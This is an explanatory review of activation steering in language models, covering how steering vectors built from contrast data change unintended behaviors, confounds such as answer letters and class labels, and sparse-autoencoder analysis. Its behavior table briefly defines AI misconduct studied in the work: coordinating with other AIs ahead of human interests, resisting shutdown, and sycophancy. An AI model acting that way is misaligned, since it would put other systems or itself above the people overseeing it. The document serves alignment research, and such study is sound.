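# How steering vectors built for one behavior change others

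## What steering vectors are and what counts as spillover

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations during text generation to strengthen or weaken one behavior. Someone who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less can compute a "sycophancy vector" from a set of example answers and subtract it from the activations. The model's weights don't change, the vector takes minutes to compute, and a single number sets its strength.

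A vector made for one behavior often changes others as well. Subtracting a sycophancy vector, for example, can leave a model less willing to affirm statements that are true. Researchers call such changes side effects, collateral effects or spillover. In practice, a vector meant to adjust a model's tone might weaken a safety behavior that nobody thought to check. There is also a scientific question of whether spillover reflects how a model organizes its behaviors or only flaws in the examples used to build the vector.

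### The residual stream and the steering rule

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps an activation, which is a vector of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, anything an experimenter adds at a middle layer remains part of the input to later layers.

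Steering consists of one such addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the coefficient that sets the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the behavior, and a negative α weakens it. All later computation uses h' instead of h.

A steering vector's effect depends heavily on the choice of layer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) also chose layers near the middle, such as layer 16 of 34 in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

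Coefficients are harder to compare between studies because the size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α. Ong and colleagues scale v to the typical length of an activation at that layer, so their α gives the size of the push as a fraction of that length. Even on this scale, models differ widely in how far they can be pushed before their text deteriorates. The limit was at most 6% for Gemma-3-4B, but up to 80% for some behaviors in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba.

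### Where the vector comes from

The usual raw material is contrast data, a set of examples with the behavior and a matching set without it. The experimenter runs the model on all of them, records the activation at the same layer each time, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (average activation with the behavior) − (average activation without it)

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the difference in means is the best constant shift in a specific sense. Given pairs of activations h₊ and h₋, one with the behavior and one without, it is the single vector v that brings h₋ + v closest to h₊ on average, measured by squared distance. If d is the difference h₊ − h₋, then v must minimize the average of ‖d − v‖², and the minimum is at the average of d. The theorem shows how well v fits the examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the examples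 differ only in the intended behavior.

Suppose a toy model has activations of just two numbers. Two flattering answers produce (3, 2) and (5, 4), which average to (4, 3). Two plain answers produce (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The difference in means is v = (3, 1). If the model's activation is (2, 5) as it writes new text, adding αv moves it to (5, 6) with α = 1, to (−1, 4) with α = −1, and to (3.5, 5.5) with α = 0.5.

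Suppose the first number tracks flattery and the second tracks answer length. Adding v = (3, 1) then adds one unit of length for every three units of flattery. This model may really become wordier when it flatters, or the two flattering examples may just have happened to be long. The vector is the same in both cases, so no calculation on v alone can show which explanation is right.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). If a second vector, built from long and short answers, is (1, 3), its cosine similarity with the flattery vector (3, 1) is (3·1 + 1·3) / (√10·√10) = 0.6. A vector (−1, 3) would score 0. For vectors of length one, a push along one also moves the activations along the other, by a fraction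 equal to the cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.7 means that 70% of the push carries over. Only experiments can show whether vectors that share a direction also change behavior in the same way.

### The Llama 2 vectors of 2023

Most later studies use or modify contrastive activation addition (CAA), a method introduced by Panickssery and colleagues. Later work often cites their paper as Rimsky and colleagues (2024) because the version published in August 2024 lists the first author under that surname. They built vectors by averaging over hundreds of pairs of prompts and used them to steer the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. An earlier method had used a single pair of prompts and had been tested only on GPT-2-XL, a much smaller model.

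Panickssery and colleagues build each pair from one question with two possible answers, marked (A) and (B). One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks in more slang; one answer consents and the other declines. The two texts in the pair are identical except for the final letter, which marks the consenting answer in the first text and the other answer in the second. The activation is recorded at that letter. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), a follow-up on the same models, explains that the last token is used because attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones, has already gathered the whole preceding context there. Panickssery and colleagues also checked that the letter affects what the model writes next. After a sycophantic letter, Llama 2 7B Chat typically went on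 to justify the sycophantic answer in its own words.

The questions came mainly from a human-written evaluation set by the AI company Anthropic. The sycophancy questions were a mix of two other Anthropic sets, and GPT-4 wrote new questions for hallucination and refusal.

| Behavior | Pairs behind the vector | What a high score means in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | Wants to work with other AI systems, ahead of human interests |
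| Corrigibility | 290 | Accepts correction and adjusts its goals to human feedback |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | Gives made-up or false information |
| Myopic reward | 950 | Prefers immediate gain and disregards the long term |
| Survival instinct | 903 | Accepts being switched off or altered |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | Puts matching the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy |
| Refusal | 408 | Declines to answer the request |

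The survival instinct row has the opposite direction from what its name suggests. Under the scoring instructions, an answer that expresses comfort with deactivation gets a 10, and in the paper's sample outputs, adding this vector makes the model accept being unplugged.

The team tested each vector on 50 held-out A/B questions and on open-ended questions. On the A/B questions, steering moved the 13-billion-parameter model's average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 up to 0.83 or down to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector barely changed the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. It raised sycophancy in the smaller model's free text, but only from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale.

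Those free-text scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text against a written rubric. Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4, warned that its scores can shift with the wording of the rubric, and checked a sample by hand. Ong and colleagues later gave their judge a one-sentence definition of the behavior and four rating levels, each with a worked example, then averaged the four ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. A second judge from another model family ranked the texts almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93). But when one of the authors rated texts for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, agreement passed the preset threshold on only four. Two LLM judges can make the same mistake, so a claim that a vector changed "empathy" is strictly a claim about what the judge scores as empathy.

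Panickssery and colleagues ran only a few tests for unintended effects. They tested all seven vectors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using ten questions from each of its 57 subjects. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which the team did not consider a significant effect. They also tested the sycophancy vector on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Adding the vector lowered the same model's score by 0.03, and subtracting it raised the score by 0.02. The paper does not report how a vector made for one of the seven behaviors affected the other six, such as whether the refusal vector changed corrigibility.

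### A definition of spillover

Spillover is a consistent change in a behavior other than the steered one, in text that is still coherent. The steered behavior is the one the vector was made for, and a measured behavior is any behavior scored while the vector is active. The literature has no settled terms for these two roles. Ong and colleagues call the steered behavior the "source" and the measured one the "target", but in most other papers "target" means the steered behavior.

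A change must be consistent to count as spillover, because some score will always move a little by chance when a model rewrites its answers. The change has to keep its direction across many prompts and be larger than what a random vector would cause. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviors under every vector they could validate and arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix. Random directions moved scores on their four-point scale by about 0.007, while the median effect that passed their significance test was 0.20 to 0.25, depending on the model.

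Under this definition, spillover can be beneficial. If subtracting a sycophancy vector slightly improves TruthfulQA scores, that improvement may be spillover.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) defines spillover more formally. The study steered answers to climate questions toward one value at a time, such as social justice, and a judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one. The "target effect" is the probability that the steered answer puts more weight on the intended value, and "spillover" is the same probability averaged over the other values, so 50% means no change. The study's main score is the target effect minus the spillover, so a low score can mean either that steering barely changed the intended value or that it also raised the others. Ordinary difference-in-means vectors on Llama-3.2-3B scored 55.2%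 on the intended value and 49.4% on the rest, a small gap because the steering hardly worked. The other values did not rise on average, though some may have risen while others fell.

Three other things can pass for spillover in a table of results.

The simplest case is general damage. Strong enough steering makes the text incoherent, which changes nearly every score. Panickssery and colleagues saw quality drop at large multipliers and kept to a smaller range. Ong and colleagues set an explicit limit. For each vector, they used the widest range of coefficients in which the steered text did not become too repetitive and its perplexity under the unsteered model was at most 20% higher than usual. Milder damage can still pass a filter like this. The 2023 MMLU results may be an example. Subtracting any of the vectors except refusal lowered the score by between 0.02 and 0.06. The six vectors target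 very different behaviors, so their similar losses look more like general damage than six separate links to knowledge. But adding the same vectors left the score about where it was, and general damage should lower it in both directions.

A second kind of false spillover is a change that exists only in the test. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the vectors the same but reassigned the letters, so that A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal". Steering still pushed the model toward the old letters (an effect of 3.00 on their scale) and slightly away from the intended meaning (−0.33). On another dataset, of moral judgments, the vectors followed the meaning. Still, a vector that favors a letter will seem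 to change any behavior tested with lettered answers. The same team re-tested three of the Llama 2 vectors and found that the refusal vector raised refusal on A/B questions but not in open text.

Sometimes the measured behavior is part of what the steered behavior means, so a change in it is not spillover. One way to check is to ask whether a text could become a clearer example of the steered behavior while the measured behavior stayed the same. If it could not, the change belongs to the steered behavior. Ong and colleagues report that a vector for minimal answers lowers "initiative" by 0.90 points in Gemma-3-4B, one of the strongest effects they list for that model. Their rubrics define a minimal answer as one restricted to what the user asked, and initiative as volunteering what the user did not ask for. These definitions are nearly opposite, so it is a stretch to call the drop a side effect.

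To see how much of the matrix is like this, Ong and colleagues looked for pairs of behaviors that exclude each other in unsteered text, meaning that a high score on one almost always came with a low score on the other. Such pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so they do not account for the general pattern. The check would not detect near-synonyms, whose scores rise together.

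### Hard cases

A vector that makes answers more thorough will usually make them longer too, because covering more points takes more words. Some added length is therefore part of the intended behavior. Repetition and long preambles are spillover, because an answer could lose them and be just as thorough. It makes sense to measure how many points answers cover at a given length, and to count words added without new points as spillover.

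Steering can also change a behavior indirectly, by changing the length of the answer. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, and longer answers have more room for caveats. Across their three models, however, response length explained at most 19% of the variation in effects. Steering toward uncertainty disclosure made the answers less thorough. This second effect counts as spillover because shared meaning cannot easily explain it. If admitting uncertainty were simply part of being thorough, more of it should not have reduced thoroughness.

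For a sycophancy vector, whether a change in agreement counts as spillover depends on whether the user is right. The 2023 rubric describes a sycophantic answer as one that prioritizes the user's beliefs over honesty and accuracy. If a user proposes eating dessert at every meal and the steered model calls it a great idea, the model is being sycophantic. But agreeing with a user who says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain sacrifices no accuracy, so if subtracting the vector makes the model hesitate there as well, that change is spillover. A test has to score true and false claims separately, because an overall agreement rate combines the two cases. Matters of opinion are harder to classify. In one of the pairs used to build the 2023 vector, a user introduces himself as a committed Sikh and asks which of two statements about Sikh teaching the model agrees with more. No fact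 settles that question, and it is unclear what accuracy would require.

TruthfulQA falls in between. Panickssery and colleagues expected the sycophancy vector to lower scores on questions where the model assumes the user is mistaken and would prefer the wrong answer. Points lost this way reflect sycophancy appearing in another test, while points lost because the model became worse at facts are spillover. The average loss of 0.03 doesn't show which kind of loss occurred.

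The 2023 rubric defines corrigibility as willingness to be corrected and to adjust one's goals in response to human feedback. A model could let its developers rewrite its goals and still be sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so a drop in confidence on plain factual questions would be spillover. The boundary is less clear when a user pushes back. A model that abandons a correct answer because someone objected has in a sense accepted a correction, though many people would call it sycophantic. Because the rubric refers to goals, a strict reading counts this as spillover, and a test should score it separately from confidence when nobody has objected. Panickssery and colleagues report no test of confidence under the corrigibility vector, so we don't know whether their vectors affect it.

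Two behaviors on their own list overlap more plainly. Corrigibility means accepting changes from humans, and an answer scores high on "survival instinct" if it accepts being deactivated or altered by humans. If the corrigibility vector raised that score, much of the rise would reflect corrigibility itself rather than a change in a separate behavior.

### Two readings

A change that survives all these checks can still have two explanations. One is that the model itself ties the behaviors together. During training it came to rely on shared internal features for both, so any effective way of moving one will tend to move the other, whatever examples went into the vector. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. After the experimenters removed from one behavior's vector the part that pointed along a second behavior's vector, steering with the remainder could still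 bring out the second behavior. The other explanation is that the tie comes from the contrast data. A difference in means includes every average difference between the two groups of examples, including unintended ones, called confounds. A confound could also survive the removal of one direction by lying along another. Spillover caused by the model should return when someone rebuilds the vector from fresh and quite different examples, while spillover caused by the data should shrink as the examples improve. A single vector may well show some of each.

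## How contrast data puts unwanted features into a vector

A little arithmetic shows how a confound gets from the contrast data into a steering vector. Suppose the behavior shifts a model's activation by a vector t, and some other feature of the text, such as a formal tone, shifts it by a vector c. The feature appears in a share p of the examples with the behavior and in a share q of the examples without it. Everything else averages out to the same vector b on both sides. The examples with the behavior then have an average activation of b + t + pc, and the others have an average of b + qc. Subtracting the second from the first gives

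v = t + (p − q)c

The vector includes any feature that is more common on one side of the contrast data than the other, weighted by the size of the imbalance. Features that are equally common on both sides therefore cancel out, even if they appear in every example.

If p = 0.9, q = 0.5, and c is twice as long as t, the unwanted part of the vector is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times as long as t. If c and t are at right angles, v has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the intended direction and 0.62 with the unwanted one. Raising the coefficient until the activation has moved by one full t also moves it 0.8 times that distance toward formality. If formality makes this model more cautious, caution will seem linked to the steered behavior, although the link comes from the choice of examples.

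Collecting more examples of the same kind makes the estimate of the vector more precise but doesn't remove the contamination. With 50 examples on each side, the observed imbalance typically differs from its true value of 0.4 by about 0.08. With 5,000 on each side, the typical error shrinks to about 0.008, and other random differences between the groups shrink at the same rate. The observed imbalance still settles at 0.4 rather than zero.

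The formula assumes that the feature adds the same c whether or not the behavior is present. It may instead add an extra vector d when the two occur together, for instance if formal refusals differ from formal answers in a way that casual ones don't. The examples with the behavior then gain pd on average, and the result is

v = t + (p − q)c + pd

Balancing the data makes p equal to q, which removes the middle term but leaves pd. So even a vector built from perfectly balanced data can contain something besides the behavior.

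### Five common confounds

The pairs below are invented. Each shows the intended behavior on one side only, and each also differs in something else.

| Confound | Steered behavior | Example with it | Example without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Refusal | "I can't help you pick that lock." | "Simmer the eggs for four minutes." |
| Length | Sycophancy | "What a clever plan! You've thought of the costs, the timing and the staff, and I can see it doing very well." | "The plan will lose money." |
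| Tone | Honesty about a lost deposit | "I'm sorry to say that your deposit is gone." | "Good news, your deposit is safe!" |
| Answer letter | Corrigibility | A question with the options "(A) I accept the change" and "(B) I refuse it", followed by "(A)" | The same question and options, followed by "(B)" |
| Class label | Spotting forged invoices | A forged invoice with the correct verdict "fake" | A forged invoice with the wrong verdict "genuine" |

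An unwanted difference between the two sides of one pair does no harm if other pairs differ in the opposite direction, but in real datasets the difference often runs the same way throughout. Most refusals are responses to dangerous requests, and praise is usually longer than a flat no. In sycophancy data, agreement with the user can be a similar confound.

Some of these unwanted features are easy to remove. Panickssery and colleagues used the same question on both sides, which cancels the question's topic. Shuffling which letter stands for the behavior brings p and q to 0.5 for each letter. Length and tone are harder to remove because they are properties of the answers, which have to differ in some way.

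The class label is the hardest unwanted feature to keep out of a vector. The correct verdict on a forged invoice is always "fake", so no selection of forged invoices can separate being right from writing that word. The experimenter also needs genuine invoices, some that the model judged correctly and some that it misjudged.

### A confound planted on purpose

An ordinary dataset with one flaw often has others, so it is hard to tell which one causes poor steering. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by introducing a flaw deliberately. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a steered model must include a given concept, such as fishing or dog training, in its replies to unrelated instructions. They grouped the instructions into five topic clusters by the similarity of their activations, then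 built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single cluster.

An LLM judge gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, was relevant to the instruction, and was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which drops sharply if any one is low. The baseline vector was the average activation for one concept minus the average over all the concepts. This closely resembles the usual difference in means, with the other concepts serving as the examples without the behavior.

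| Data | Vector | Score | Cosine similarity with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | Baseline | 0.565 | – |
| Topic-skewed | Baseline | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Topic-skewed | Baseline with the topic direction removed | 0.583 | 0 by construction |
| Topic-skewed | Baseline after a filter that uses no topic labels | 0.543 | 0.071 |

Skewing the topics cut the baseline's score by 46%. To remove the topic, the team used its topic labels to find a unit vector u and subtracted the steering vector v's component along u, leaving v − (u·v)u. The score rose to 0.583, slightly above the score on the natural mix.

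This is causal evidence because the experimenters controlled both the flaw and its removal. They changed the mix of topics while keeping the concepts and the amount of data the same, and the score fell. The score recovered when they removed one direction from the vector. Removing a direction cannot add information about the concept, so the vector must already have contained a good estimate of it along with the topic. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the skewed dataset gave a poor estimate of the concept because it was less varied.

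A vector of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction has a perpendicular component of length only √(1 − 0.849²) ≈ 0.53, which has to contain everything else, including the concept. Raising the coefficient scales both components by the same factor. The skew must have differed between a concept's own examples and the average they were compared with, since an equal skew would have cancelled out.

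The experiment is limited as evidence about spillover because its score measures how well steering worked, and the reported figures don't show whether the replies drifted toward the planted topic or just became less fluent. On other AxBench replies from the same study, 23 human raters ranked five steering methods in the same order as the judge, but their fluency ratings of individual replies correlated only weakly with the judge's (rank correlation 0.19). A 90% skew is also extreme, and the team could remove the topic so cleanly because it knew what it had planted.

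The label-free filter keeps only the parts of a vector along which examples of the intended concept vary more than examples of other concepts do. It raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points in each of three models when applied to plain difference-in-means vectors from data with no planted flaw. This suggests that ordinary data may well have contained confounds too. But the filter removes many directions at once, so the gain doesn't show which features had lowered the scores.

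### Uneven effects in balanced data

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about unintended features in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them from the same Anthropic collection that Panickssery and colleagues had used, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, but this team also looked at individual questions.

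For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they measured how much the model preferred the answer with the behavior to the one without it. The measure was the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The slope of a line fitted to the seven results is the question's "steerability". A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away from the behavior.

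The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative. The slopes for the corrigibility questions formed a single group around a fairly high value, while those for the myopic reward questions split into two groups. Averaging the slopes hides such a split. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and half have a slope of −1, the average is 0.5, which could be mistaken for a modest but dependable effect.

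Part of the variation between questions came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomized which letter stood for the behavior, and whether "Yes" or "No" did where those were the answers, so that neither could enter the vector through a simple imbalance. The vectors still worked better when the behavior's answer had a particular letter. Corrigibility was easier to steer when its answer was B, while in a dataset on whether the model is aware of being a language model, steering was easier when the answer was A. These format effects explained a large part of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

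The extra term in the derivation is one possible explanation. If choosing the corrigible answer shifts the activation differently when that answer is B, balancing the letters leaves half of d in the vector. Alternatively, the vector may have contained no unintended features, and the model may have reacted to it more strongly on some questions. Tan and colleagues suspected that their vectors contained unintended features, but their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

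Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This doesn't by itself show that spillover comes from the data, because each dataset comes with its own behavior, and some behaviors may be easier to steer in any model. They raise the possibility that different models arrive at similar internal concepts, in which case the correlation would also reflect something about the models.

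The 2024 study could only look for patterns in biases already in its datasets. Later, Xenos and colleagues controlled the size of a confound, and Gao and colleagues built vectors and then reassigned the answer letters at test time. Another 2026 study looked at the class label, where shuffling the answer format doesn't help.

### When being right always means the same word

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a task in which the model reads a premise and decides whether a second statement follows from it ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered "entailment" almost every time. For example, given the premise that Alice is married to Bob, it accepted that Alice is married to Alice. It missed all 4,957 contradictions in a set of 16,384 items,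 but was still about 70% accurate because most items were entailments.

The natural remedy is to build the vector from the model's successes and failures. According to their paper's appendix, Yuan and Vlachos took the average activations for 100 contradictions that the model had labeled correctly and subtracted the average for 100 that it had missed. Both groups contained only contradictions, so the subject matter was balanced, but every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment". For the label, p is therefore 1 and q is 0, the largest possible imbalance, and the vector contains all of c. The paper's main text describes the two groups differently, but there too the label almost perfectly matches success or failure.

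Applying the vector only to contradictions raised accuracy to 100%. The model could have reached that score either by learning to recognize contradictions or merely by being pushed toward writing "contradiction".

Yuan and Vlachos separated these possibilities with a test called cross-rule transfer. They applied the vector to other logical rules, for which the correct answer was "entailment". One such rule says that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice. A vector that improved reasoning should not lower accuracy on these rules, whereas one that pushed the model toward a particular word should produce errors of one kind. Steering reduced accuracy on 500 items from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers after steering were false contradictions.

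Other results also suggest that the vector acts on the label. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Steering only at the final label gave the full improvement on contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning gave none. Adding a constant directly to the label word's score gave the same accuracy as the vector on 100 items from each of three other reasoning benchmarks.

Yuan and Vlachos replaced the difference in means with the first principal component, the direction along which the same activations varied most, but this barely helped. Accuracy on the rules the model already knew still fell, this time to 44.2%. This suggests that averaging did not cause the drop, since a different method extracted much the same unwanted direction from the same data.

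Their claim that no intermediate strength restores contradictions without damaging the other rules needs caution, because they ran the test at a strength of 1.5. In their own sweep of strengths, accuracy on the original task is perfect from 0.25 to 1.0 and collapses only at 1.5. If those figures are right, the 40.4% is partly a result of steering too strongly. The vector could still do no more than push the model toward a word. A model might represent contradictions differently from entailments but need too much evidence before it writes "contradiction", and steering at the right strength would then correct its answers without changing its reasoning.

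Yuan and Vlachos did not measure the cosine similarity between their vector and the direction that separates the two label words. They propose balancing the labels across successes and failures but report no test of a vector built that way. If balancing the labels removed the damage, the evidence that the data caused it would be much stronger.

A single word in the contrast data could explain why this vector improves one kind of logic and damages another. A reader who saw only a table of cross-effects might instead conclude that the model trades the two off internally.

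### Looking inside the corrigibility vector

A sparse autoencoder seems suited to finding unwanted features in a steering vector. Researchers train this separate network to split a model's activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match something people can recognize, such as a topic or a style, so feeding a steering vector into the autoencoder might show which features the vector contains.

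In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) studied a corrigibility vector for Google's Gemma 2 2B, built from the 290 contrast pairs that Panickssery and colleagues had used. All the questions in these pairs are about changes to the model's behavior. In one, the model is told that it will give less help to users on free plans and asked whether it consents. Mayne and colleagues therefore suspected that the vector might include features related to computer science and language models, but they did not test this.

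Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so a plain computing feature appears on both sides and cancels. The extra term d could survive if agreeing to a software change shifts the activation differently from agreeing to other kinds of correction. With p and q both equal to 1, the vector is t + d. Reweighting these 290 pairs could not separate t from d, because every pair includes the topic. The experimenter would need new questions, perhaps about accepting corrections to a recipe or a chess analysis.

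The autoencoder could not settle the question, because Mayne and colleagues got nearly the same output from it for the corrigibility vector as for a vector of zeros, which has no contents. The strongest feature, number 4888, had a value of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and four of the five strongest features were the same for both.

The autoencoder adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each feature before deciding whether it is active. Ordinary activations are long enough for their contents to outweigh the bias, but steering vectors are much shorter. Stretching the vector to a normal length doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary activations also share a constant background that is strongly negative along feature 4888, and the bias for that feature, 86.20, offsets it. Subtracting one group of examples from another removes the background but not the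 bias, so feature 4888 ranked first for all seven behaviors from the 2023 study.

A second problem is that a difference in means can contain a negative amount of a feature. Of the features active on the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were stronger on the side *without* the behavior. The autoencoder allows no feature values below zero, so these features appear to be absent.

An autoencoder can report a misleading feature in place of one that the vector contains in a negative amount. Feature 14004 was active on the non-corrigible answers but not on the corrigible ones, so the vector contained a negative amount of it. The autoencoder instead reported a positive amount of feature 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82). Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of answer, so someone using the autoencoder's output to look for confounds might wrongly blame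 it.

Mayne and colleagues suggested using the autoencoder to split up each ordinary activation first and subtracting afterward. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They ran the activations from both sides of the contrast data through an autoencoder and kept the features whose average values differed most between the sides, in either direction. They then rebuilt the activations from those features alone and computed a new difference in means, which they called a denoised vector.

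If irrelevant features had been weakening the original vectors, the denoised ones should steer better. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. The team measured how many more of 50 open-ended prompts produced the desired behavior with steering than without it. For sycophancy, the original vector gained 16 percentage points and the denoised versions gained 20 to 26, depending on how many features the team kept. For corrigibility, the original gained 14 points and the denoised versions gained 10 to 18. Every denoised refusal vector did worse than the original. Each prompt counts for two points, so the best of four settings for corrigibility beat the original by two prompts.

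Zhao and colleagues also added the discarded features back in increasing amounts, and steering generally became less successful. But they did not identify what these features represented, and amplifying almost any irrelevant feature could have a similar effect.

The method is also a poor test for confounds because it selects features by how much they differ between the two sides. The features it discards are mostly random differences that a larger dataset would reduce anyway. It would probably keep a confound that appears in 90% of the examples with the behavior and 50% of the others, because that difference is large.

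## How the form of the test creates or hides spillover

Suppose a steering vector's only effect is to raise the model's score for the letter "A" relative to "B" by 1 on every question. An experimenter tries it on a two-choice test of an unrelated behavior, such as preferring immediate rewards, and "A" is the impatient answer in 70% of the questions. On those questions, the relative score of the impatient answer rises by 1, and on the other 30% it falls by 1. The average change is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4. In a table of results, this would look like spillover from the steered behavior to impatience. If "A" were the impatient answer in half the questions, the average change would be zero.

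Shuffling the letters at random only approximates this balance. In a test of 50 questions, the share of "A" is typically about 7 percentage points away from 50%, which leaves a false effect of about 0.14. The imbalance is the same for every vector tested on those questions, so averaging over many vectors that favor "A" doesn't remove the error.

A test's answer encoding is the way it presents the possible answers, including which letter stands for which answer, what order the answers appear in, and whether the model replies in words. A vector can pick up a preference for a letter from its contrast data, but this preference looks like spillover only if it can affect the test score.

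### Changing the letters while keeping the vector

Gao and colleagues built their social-norm vectors from NormBank, a dataset in which one detail changes how people judge the same act. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. From pairs like this, they computed three vectors for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: from taboo toward normal, from taboo toward expected, and from normal toward expected. They used up to 2,048 pairs per vector and recorded the activation just before the model answered, after it had processed the list of options (A for taboo, B for normal, C for expected). When they reassigned the letters, the vectors kept pushing toward the old ones.

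They then kept the vector, layer and steering strength fixed and tested new pairs under all six ways of matching the three labels to the three letters. In one version, expected is A and taboo is B. If the vector from taboo toward expected acts on meaning, steering with it should raise A relative to B. If it acts on the original letters, steering should raise C relative to A. Each effect is the change in the difference between two log probabilities, minus the change that random vectors of the same length cause.

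| Labels on A, B and C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two effects are identical, so an experimenter who tested only that version would report strong control over social judgments. In every other version, the letter effect is larger.

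The vectors may still contain something about social norms despite the negative numbers. Gao and colleagues don't estimate how much, but their figures allow a rough estimate. It assumes that each vector adds one fixed push to the letters and another to the labels. In the last three rows of the table, where two labels have traded letters, averaging over the three vectors isolates the letter push in the letter effect and the label push in the meaning effect. Those effects average 3.63 and 0.92. Their sum, 4.55, is close to the 4.63 gain with the original letters, so the assumption seems reasonable. On this estimate, about 80% of the original gain came from letters and 20% from meaning. When all three labels move, part of the letter push works against the intended label, which makes the meaning effect negative.

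When the experimenters varied the letters and the order of the rows independently, the letter mattered more than the row in all four models, so an answer's place in the list doesn't explain the letter effect. Neither does confusion over the new key, since the effect persisted on pairs that the unsteered models answered correctly under all six assignments. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3 weakened the effect in every model. In Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 3.36 to 0.28 with X, Y and Z and to 0.42 with 1, 2 and 3. Averaged over all these versions, Qwen2.5-7B's meaning effect exceeded its letter effect by 0.65, an exception to the general pattern.

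The results also depend on when the experimenter records the activation. When Gao and colleagues computed the vectors at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the question and the options, the letter effect, an artifact of the test, fell by 98%. But the meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007 on a probability scale, so recording earlier did not produce a vector that steers judgments.

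With vectors of equal length, the letter effect was smaller than the meaning effect halfway through the models but larger at the later layers tested. Panickssery et al. and Ong et al. steered at or before the middle of their models, so the letter effect may be less of a problem for their vectors than for those in the table, which come from layers about three-quarters of the way through.

A small part of each vector produces almost all of the letter effect. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues calculated the direction in which a tiny change to the activation would most change the model's preference for one letter over another. They summarized the results with 4 to 16 directions in each model. The steering vector's component along these directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the other 84.6% kept 1.0%. Since √0.154 ≈ 0.39, the whole vector has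 a cosine similarity of only about 0.39 with that component. A low cosine similarity with a suspected confound is therefore weak evidence that the confound isn't causing the vector's effect. Removing the component didn't reveal a hidden effect on meaning. The remainder moved the intended label by 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector.

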